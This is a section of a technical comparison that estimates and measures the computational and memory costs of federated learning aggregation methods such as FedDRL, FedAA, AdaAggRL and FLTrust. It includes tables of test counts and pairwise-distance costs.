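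### What the agents cost

The FedDRL paper reports about 25,000 training iterations with one agent and 8,000 to 10,000 with twenty agents in parallel. These figures are approximate because its text and table give different iteration limits. Training with twenty agents takes less than half as many iterations, but if each agent tests one merged model per iteration, it needs 160,000 to 200,000 tests in total, or six to eight times as much computation as training with one.

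Testing costs far more than merging. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so merging ten of them takes about 110 million multiplications. Classifying one CIFAR-10 image with the usual version of this network takes roughly half a billion, so a test on 1,000 images takes 500 billion. On a processor that performs ten trillion multiplications a second, the costs would be:

| Method for ten clients | Tests | Time |
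|---|---|---|
| Drop one client at a time | At most 55 | 3 seconds |
| Test every subset | 1,023 | 51 seconds |
| Train one agent | 25,000 | 21 minutes |

These are rough estimates that leave out the agent's own networks. If FedDRL needed 25,000 iterations in each of its 100 rounds, the last row would total about 35 hours. Searching every subset gets harder with more clients, since 15 clients have 32,767 subsets, but dropping one client at a time would still need at most 120 tests.

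FedAA tests only one merged model per round but computes the distance between every pair of clients. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clients, and the computation for each pair grows in proportion to model size. The table counts one multiplication per parameter for each pair.

| Clients | Pairs | 62,006 parameters | 11 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 2.8 million | 0.5 billion |
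| 100 | 4,950 | 307 million | 54 billion |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 31 billion | 5.5 trillion |

Even computing all the distances between 100 ResNet-18 models takes only about a tenth of the computation needed to test one model on 1,000 images. The distances would take more computation than testing every client's model once only above around 90,000 clients per round. Memory is a more immediate problem, since 100 such models take up 4.4 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. FedLAW needs twice that because it holds two gradients per client while it updates its weights.

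The measured running times fit these estimates. On CIFAR-10, FedAA took 14,392 seconds, about 10% longer than Ditto's 13,096. But Ditto is itself slow because its clients train a personal model as well as the shared one, so the overhead compared with plain FedAvg could be larger.

AdaAggRL took 7.2 seconds per round and FLTrust took 3.6, which adds up to an hour and half an hour over 500 rounds. Much of the difference probably comes from reconstructing data, which takes 30 steps for each of ten clients in every round. These times don't include training the agent in simulation. If the server has to wait between one and ten minutes for its clients, 3.6 extra seconds lengthen a round by at most 6%, so a trained agent is practical to run. Training the agent takes more time, and FedDRL's design repeats that training in every round.
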